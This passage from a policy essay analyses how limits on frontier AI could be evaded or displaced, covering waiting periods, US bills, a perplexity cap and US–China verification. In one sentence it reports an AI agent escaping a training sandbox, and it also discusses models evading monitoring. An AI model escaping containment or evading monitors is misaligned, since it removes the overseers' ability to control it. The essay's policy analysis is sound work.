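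Geoengineering, or deliberately cooling the planet, is a stronger example. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that it could be worth $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion, yet opposition from scientists and activists has effectively prevented even small experiments. In 2006 the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on discussing it, and the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years. The increase suggests that the taboo had been holding research back and that one respected scientist could weaken it.

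AI Impacts itself gives the best reply, which is that it is unclear who could have captured the value of these technologies. A cooler planet benefits everyone, so a company that paid to cool it would receive little of the gain. Vaccine makers could have saved many lives by deliberately infecting volunteers to test COVID-19 vaccines sooner, but they might not have sold more doses. These cases may therefore show how little people do when most of the benefit would go to others. This objection applies less to nuclear power, because AI Impacts estimates that replacing coal with it could save the US tens of billions of dollars a year.

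The evidence is also sparse. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists only three investigated cases: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that infect volunteers. It marks the others, including human genetic engineering and several kinds of weapon, as plausible but not investigated. The group acknowledges that the Soviet biological weapons programme is a problem for its argument. In that case, a military that wanted the weapons could keep them for itself.

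The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because Marchant and Pope doubt that law can stop research, while Grace and AI Impacts count any form of restraint, including stigma and scientists' own choices. In AI Impacts' studies of nuclear power and vaccine trials, strong social norms supported enforceable rules.

### Why the record is misleading

Famous cases are a poor sample of all restrictions. Matthijs Maas argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people remember dangerous new weapons and failed arms control, while weapons that nobody built become obscure. For example, governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they considered or began. People may also assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked, and so overlook the decision to stop.

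The distortion could be large. If 16 of 20 restrictions succeeded, and historians heard of all four failures but only a quarter of the successes, they would know of four successes and four failures. They would then estimate a failure rate of 50% instead of the true 20%.

Searching for successes creates the opposite problem. AI Impacts set out to find technologies that people had declined, so its list cannot show how often restraint works. Maas's list includes projects that ended for reasons unrelated to danger, such as French hovertrains, which were abandoned because of conflicts of interest among state officials. A secret programme that nobody has discovered would also count as a success. Even the stem cell study covers an unusual case, because Furman and colleagues deliberately chose a setting where they expected evasion to be most likely.

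The seven rules in the table also had different aims, such as keeping taxpayers' money out of embryo destruction, buying time for the NSA and keeping the US ahead in AI. Ranking them all by how much activity they stopped would judge some of them by a goal they were never meant to achieve.

### When relocation lowers or raises risk

Work that moves abroad may still become less dangerous, partly because moving takes time. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) presents an economic model in which people learn about a risky, irreversible technology both by developing it and by waiting. Restraint now keeps open the option of stopping later if waiting reveals that the technology is too dangerous. But people who delay also forgo the technology's benefits and whatever they would have learned by developing it. The paper argues that the 2023 call to pause giant AI experiments now looks premature, because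 later systems did not cause significant harm and building them taught researchers a great deal.

Moving can also make the work more expensive. If each experiment costs twice as much abroad, a team with a fixed budget can run only half as many. Total risk then falls unless each experiment becomes at least twice as dangerous.

A new host may be safer than the old one, or at least easier to influence than a secret operation. For example, the US has more control over rented chips in Malaysia than over smuggled chips in China, so it should prefer relocation to concealment even if the same amount of computing power escapes its restrictions either way.

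Risk rises when the new host has weaker oversight, as with the mitochondrial replacement completed in Mexico, or when a laboratory continues its work after losing a foreign grant and the safety conditions attached to it. If scientists have to train partners abroad to keep a project going, those partners will still know how to do the work after the restriction ends.

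## What the cases imply for limits on frontier AI development

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, and only a few companies can make those chips or afford so many. Such training resembles the chip trade, where, by the middle estimate, smugglers replaced about 29% of the purchases China lost, and buyers went without the rest even though they badly wanted them.

The finished model is more like encryption software, because its parameters are a file that anyone with access can copy. Unlike strong encryption, which ran on any home computer, the largest models need a server full of AI chips. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so a chip limit does much less to hold back someone who already has the file.

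Training methods spread even more easily, through publications and through people who change jobs. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and has asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them. He says rivals then become more interested in that practice. If he is right, one company's restraint can lead others to adopt it, making leakage negative, though he is describing his own company's influence. Researchers who dislike one company's limits can also join a rival nearby. Moving abroad is harder, and few gene-editing researchers did so, but AI researchers might behave differently.

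The computing power needed for a given capability also keeps falling. If it falls by two thirds a year, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,700 in three years, which many more organisations could obtain. A limit on computing power would therefore delay the spread of a capability but could not prevent it permanently.

### Proposals in the United States

Amodei's November 2026 essay proposes a law that would apply to a company's internal work as well as its products. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the law's main parts. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Outsiders would test the models, evaluators would work inside each company, and the government could block a release or a training run. Congress would also limit how fast capabilities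 advance across the industry.

The law would impose a waiting period before a model with "significantly greater capabilities" could help improve its successors. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. Parekh notes that Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days for the law, while Anthropic has adopted only 14 days for itself.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that AI might need six more generations to reach a critical level once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, and six of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thought an "extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, and even the longer total only just reaches that.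 The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait. A company could also avoid the waits by training a series of models, none "significantly" more capable than the last, much as Nvidia designed chips to fit under the export limits.

Three bills in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They differ in the displacement they invite:

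- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A developer that expected a refusal could keep the model and use it internally.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies, so they could see internal use. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Developers could hurry to finish their riskiest projects first.
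- The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so developers would have little reason to move or hide anything, but it might not reduce much either.

The original FRONTIER Act set duties according to the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). This spares small companies paperwork, but it is a weakness if they can train dangerous models. Any of these bills may also fail, because although Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, a Columbia University professor told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto AI regulation.

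The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes furthest. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The stem cell evidence suggests that a ban on conduct would reduce domestic work far more than a funding rule would. A ban would also give American companies the strongest reason to leave. They could not quickly move their data centres, but the chip rule of November 2026 exempts American-owned buyers from its new licence requirement in Malaysia and four other countries. Unless Congress closed that exemption, American companies could build the banned systems abroad.

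An agreement between the United States and China would cover the two countries with the leading developers. So far they have done little more than prepare for one. Amodei welcomes White House steps toward an incident hotline with China. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that President Trump said in November that he and President Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details.

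| Proposal | Who could continue | Where, and how soon | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | US companies using older models; foreign developers | In the same offices or abroad, at once | Evaluators inside the US companies |
| MONITOR Act | Developers that keep a model internal | In the same offices, at once | Mainly the company's own staff |
| SAFE AI Act | Every developer at first | In the same offices, until the rules start | Government evaluators, once in place |
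| FRONTIER Act | Nearly everyone | No need to move | The regulator, in part |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Foreign developers; US companies that move | Abroad, at once for foreign developers and after building data centres for the others | Intelligence agencies, if the sites are large |
| US–China agreement | Secret projects; developers in other countries | Hidden sites or third countries, probably after some delay | Inspectors, if the agreement allows them |

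### The dispute over capping perplexity

In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argue that developers themselves should agree on shared limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), had proposed about a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

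Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model gives a probability to every token that could come next. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

loss = average of −ln p

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower score. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Perplexity does not measure what the model gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards it for solving problems or writing working code.

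A perplexity cap has one clear advantage over a compute threshold. If a developer finds a way to pretrain an equally good model with half the chips, the training compute falls but the model's perplexity stays the same, so the cap still applies.

However, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, who supports shared measures, objects in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that a cap would miss much of what makes models capable. According to his figures, reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and the later o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A cap set between those two losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

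Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A cap on pretraining scores at GPT-4's level would therefore have allowed nearly all of the company's progress in that time. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a cap would slow OpenAI more now than it would have then.

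Kaplan also argues that companies could cheat while giving up almost nothing, by changing their training so that the loss looks worse but the model is just as capable. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns zero probability to any text containing it, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would easily spot this trick but might miss a subtler one.

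Ivanov also estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. He fitted the capability scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to the perplexity of the pretrained model and the release date. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of the progress would have continued under a cap (95% interval: 35% to 75%).

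Progress under a cap could be faster than the estimated 52%, because companies would put more money and staff into reinforcement learning. It could also be slower, because open-weight developers can train on the outputs of stronger closed models, and those outputs would improve more slowly if the cap applied to everyone. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. Still, the estimate is the only direct measurement of substitution under this proposal, and it suggests that a cap would slow progress considerably without stopping it.

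Kaplan's third objection is that a cap would push companies toward reinforcement learning, the riskier stage of training, which could make this substitution harmful. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks in which a model earns rewards, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. On Ivanov's figures, the cap would raise total risk if each point of progress became more than about 1.9 times as risky as before (13.3 ÷ 6.9). Nobody has measured that ratio. Kaplan's concern is plausible, but the evidence that reinforcement learning carries special risks does not establish that they are large enough to outweigh a slowdown of nearly half.

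Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, accept most of these criticisms but still support a cap. They would want outside auditors to read the training code and data, and to retrain models briefly to bring out any hidden ability. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods that the cap did not yet allow them to use. Someone could steal those methods, or a company could apply them all at once when the cap ended. They would therefore also limit research on such methods, though this limit would be harder to check because the research can consist of ideas and small experiments.

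The two companies disagree less than their dispute suggests. Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and Kaplan wants to add measures of how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The larger gap in OpenAI's proposal is enforcement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI has not said where the first limit would be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

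### Whether a US limit would hand the lead to China

The argument against a unilateral US limit has four premises:

1. Chinese developers are close enough to catch up while the limit lasts.
2. They have enough computing power to keep advancing without American progress to follow.
3. They would keep advancing instead of slowing down as well.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the dangers the limit prevents.

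The first premise depends on the length and strictness of the limit. Chinese models are about four months behind on general indexes and eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks. If both countries' pace is expressed as a share of the current American pace, then

months to catch up = lag ÷ (Chinese pace − American pace)

The table uses Ivanov's 52% for a perplexity cap that applied only in the US. The 75% in the last row is an assumption, included because Chinese developers might slow down if they had fewer American advances to learn from.

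| | 4-month lag | 9-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| US stops, China's pace unchanged | 4 months | 9 months |
| US slows to 52%, China's pace unchanged | 8 months | 19 months |
| US slows to 52%, China slows to 75% | 17 months | 39 months |

The US would probably lose its lead if it halted fully for a year and China's pace did not change. A single wait of 60 to 90 days would not erase the lead, although repeated waits could add up. Leading American companies also have unreleased models, so their actual lead may be longer than these lags.

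Chip supply makes the second premise doubtful. By middle estimates, companies in China had about 10% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei's output will be no more than about a hundredth of Nvidia's through 2028. That supply may be enough to match today's American models, since more efficient methods keep reducing the computing power needed. Pulling well ahead would be harder, because developers at the frontier also need chips for experiments that fail.

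A US limit could ease China's chip shortage. If American companies bought fewer chips, Nvidia would have more to sell elsewhere, and some of those chips would reach Chinese developers through rental or smuggling. Amodei therefore wants to combine domestic limits with tighter export controls, a block on Chinese access to foreign data centres, better protection for model parameters, and action against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) names three chip bills that Amodei supports, and agrees with him that the US has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

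The third premise is a prediction about how the Chinese government would act. The Soviet biological weapons programme is the most worrying precedent, because it expanded as the American one closed, and the KGB told the programme's scientists that the Americans were cheating. Chinese officials might similarly doubt that the US had slowed down unless they could check. However, Soviet leaders had other reasons to expand their programme, and it did not depend on chips that a rival controlled. China also has its own reasons to fear losing control of AI, though nobody knows how much commercial advantage it would give up to reduce that risk.

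Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, disputes the fourth premise. He agrees that the US cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He asks how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If AI did become powerful enough to outweigh these, he sees no reason to assume that the US would still control it. However, a small lead in models could grow quickly if AI speeds up AI research, which would make both a Chinese lead and an uncontrolled American lead more dangerous.

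A limit could also push work into secret projects in either country. An American company might hide a training run from regulators, or a government might take over work it had forbidden companies to do. Amodei warns that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. Secret state projects are more worrying, because a government can supply money and electricity and keep evaluators out, but some would exist even without a limit.

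The argument is therefore strong against a long American halt with weak export controls, but much weaker against short waits or a moderate slowdown combined with strict export controls. OpenAI makes a similar argument about companies. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and wants shared rules so that companies don't fall behind by being cautious.

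### What inspectors could detect

Large training runs need buildings and electricity that are hard to hide. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, which would take about 81 million H100-hours at the speed of Meta's Llama run. To finish in 90 days, a developer would need about 37,500 H100s, drawing about 49 megawatts. A run at the EU threshold, a tenth as large, would need only about 3,750 chips and 5 megawatts, so it could fit in an ordinary data centre.

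Outsiders can estimate a large site's capacity, as Epoch AI did for Huawei's data centre at Horinger, which has more than twice the capacity the larger run would need. But satellite images cannot show whether the chips are training a model or serving customers. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to detect from outside, because much of it consists of a model producing answers, which is also what a model does when serving customers.

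Counting chips can reveal a site that satellites miss, but only if the records are good. The 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not at first find at Megaspeed would have been more than enough for the larger run. The smuggled chips estimated to be in China by the end of 2025 would have been enough for about 17 such runs at once if one developer had controlled them all.

Evaluators inside a company can see far more than satellites can, including the training code, the data, and how staff use a model before release. Amodei's September essay calls them the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Unlike satellites, these auditors could check whether a company is complying with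 a waiting period or a perplexity cap.

Inspectors can check only the sites they know about. Chemical weapons inspectors, for example, confirmed the destruction of declared stocks but missed one that Libya had hidden. An agreement with China would face the same problem, so it would need inspectors to check declared sites, and intelligence and chip records to look for undeclared ones. Even together, these methods would be much better at finding a new frontier-scale training run than a stolen model, a small efficient run or a new algorithm.

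### Design choices the cases favour

A government that limits frontier AI development at home should also restrict rivals' access to the chips they would need to overtake it. The chip controls withheld a good deal of computing power despite smuggling, while the encryption controls, which tried to contain something people could copy, did little to stop determined users. Governments should therefore focus mainly on controlling training, and secure a model's parameters before anyone can copy them.

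Limits on frontier AI development should cover dangerous work regardless of who pays for it or whether the company plans to sell the result. Donors and states replaced some of the missing federal money for stem cell research, and private research on dangerous pathogens remains legal under US federal policy. A rule that applied only when a company released a model would similarly fail to cover dangerous work on unreleased models.

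No single numerical limit is likely to work for long. Nvidia redesigned its chips around the first export limit, and the 40-bit limit on encryption keys soon lagged behind computing power. Epoch AI's *three issues undermining compute based ai policies* argues that compute adds different amounts of capability at different stages of training. Measuring finished models would cover all the stages. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) would also track the share of model development done by AI and whether people are getting better at monitoring it. But when there are several measures, companies and regulators can argue over the overall result, as scientists and officials argued over the definition of gain-of-function research.

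Developers should not decide whether a rule applies to them. The HHS review of enhanced pathogens relied on researchers and funders to refer projects and may have missed much of the relevant work. Independent evaluators would reduce this problem in AI if developers could not choose lenient ones or dismiss them for reporting a violation.

Restraint can also spread only if rivals can see it. Inspections let rivals see restraint on chemical weapons, but the biological weapons treaty had no inspections. Irving proposes that a company pause, then resume if others do not follow. This would limit the harm from misplaced trust, but the company would need some way to tell whether the others had paused.

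Regulators should enforce a limit soon after announcing it. Some Chinese companies tried to reserve foreign computing power before the November 2026 rule took effect, and AI developers would have the same reason to rush. But regulators should lift a limit gradually. Larsen and colleagues warn that a company with a store of unused methods could catch up very quickly once a limit was relaxed, and mention gradual lifting as one way to possibly avoid this. Gradual lifting would also leave more time to test the resulting models.
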